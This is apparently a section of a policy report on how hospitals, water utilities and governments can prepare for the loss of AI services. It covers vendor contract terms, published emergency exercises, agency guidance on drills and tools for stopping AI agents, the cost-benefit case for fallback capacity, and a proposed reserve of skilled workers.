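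Important customers don't always need service urgently. A hospital's billing department can wait for weeks, while a small ambulance service may have only minutes. It would be fairer for a provider to rank customers by the work they do, and list only those that have tested a fallback, than to rank them by how soon serious harm would begin given their fallbacks. Ranking by time to harm would put customers who had spent nothing on a fallback ahead of those who had prepared, which would discourage others from preparing.

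Customers can put some of this into their contracts. The water utility should ask its vendors to do the following:

- announce any change of model or cloud company before making it
- telephone a named person before a planned halt, or as soon as possible after an emergency one
- name the substitute model and allow the utility to test it
- pass the utility's priority status to the model's provider
- hand over a record of the AI's recent decisions

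A small utility may have too little bargaining power to get all of this, though several utilities that buy from the same vendor could negotiate together. Compensation is a poor substitute. If the utility pays $5,000 a month and the contract refunds a tenth of that after an outage, the $500 refund would pay for about two extra shifts.

### What have people learned from exercises?

Published exercises on AI emergencies have mostly tested governments. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which former federal officials and others played US policymakers. In the scenario, China exploited Americans' anger about AI, including over lost jobs, and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify the attacker quickly enough to respond. They also found serious gaps in co-ordination between federal and state governments.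 State and local officials might face the attack first, without understanding the systems involved or having clear communication with federal agencies.

These findings are players' judgements from a game about foreign interference, so they are only indirect evidence about AI halts. The gap between federal and local officials still matters because a federal department could stop a service while city hospitals and water companies dealt with the consequences. A useful follow-up would include those operators and have them carry out the halt they were told about.

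AI companies run exercises but publish little about them. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have worked through scenarios in which AI damages power, water, financial or communication systems. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Planners reportedly expect that Congress would try to slow or shut down AI development after a major incident, and would find this hard. Hospitals and utilities could learn more from these exercises if the companies published how long each step took and whether they failed to warn any customers.

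In October 2026, three US government agencies recommended drills among other voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies also recommend severity scores, outside auditors and tools for stopping agents quickly, and say that leaders should be satisfied with the risks before work starts or resumes. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses would make good material for drills because they are more common than disasters and show which controls almost failed.

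Nobody seems to have published an exercise in which a hospital or water company lost only its AI. Such an exercise need not be expensive, since 20 people working on it for four hours at $40 an hour would cost $3,200 in wages.

### Who pays for spare capacity?

A company has a financial reason to prepare only if:

yearly probability of a halt × loss the company would avoid > yearly cost of preparing

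Suppose the chance of a long AI halt is 5% a year and preparation costs the water utility $50,000 a year. Without preparation, a halt would cost the utility $500,000 and its customers another $5 million. If preparation prevents all these losses, it saves the utility an average of $25,000 a year, so a manager who considers only the utility's own costs would refuse to pay for it. But the average saving for the utility and its customers combined is $275,000 a year, more than five times the cost of preparation. NATS had a similar reason to underprepare for the failure of its flight-planning software.

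A regulator could let the utility recover the $50,000 through its bills, which would cost each of its 300,000 customers about 17 cents a year. The regulator should also require a successful test, because otherwise the utility might collect the money and never prepare to use the plan. Hospitals with fixed budgets would need public money or would have to cut other spending. If governments required safe fallback, AI providers would pay for it first and probably pass most of the cost on to their customers. That seems fair, because the heaviest users of AI would pay the most.

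Utilities could save money by sharing reserve staff, but this works badly for AI halts. If ten utilities each need five extra people during a failure, and only one has a failure at a time, a shared pool of five is enough. If all ten rely on the same model and lose it on the same day, they need 50.

RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) proposes a larger reserve that governments would co-ordinate, with funded training places, payments to keep experienced workers, written procedures, and a pool of people who take part in drills and regularly renew their qualifications. RAND argues that markets are good at cutting costs but often fail to preserve enough capacity for emergencies. Its example is COBOL, an old programming language that few people still learn. When millions of Americans lost their jobs at the start of COVID-19, states had to bring COBOL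 programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running.

The reserve would be expensive, and RAND accepts that it may look unproductive until somebody needs it. Governments could begin with jobs that take years to learn and cannot wait during an outage, such as operating an electricity grid. Sorting maintenance reports is less urgent to cover, because a utility can train someone to do it in weeks.

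Pendleton and colleagues argue that companies should build in protection now, before AI becomes so embedded in infrastructure that changes are difficult and prohibitively expensive. The hypothetical water utility could have installed controllers cheaply at each of its six new pumping stations during construction, when electricians were already on site. Because the AI was working, the utility left the controllers out to save money.
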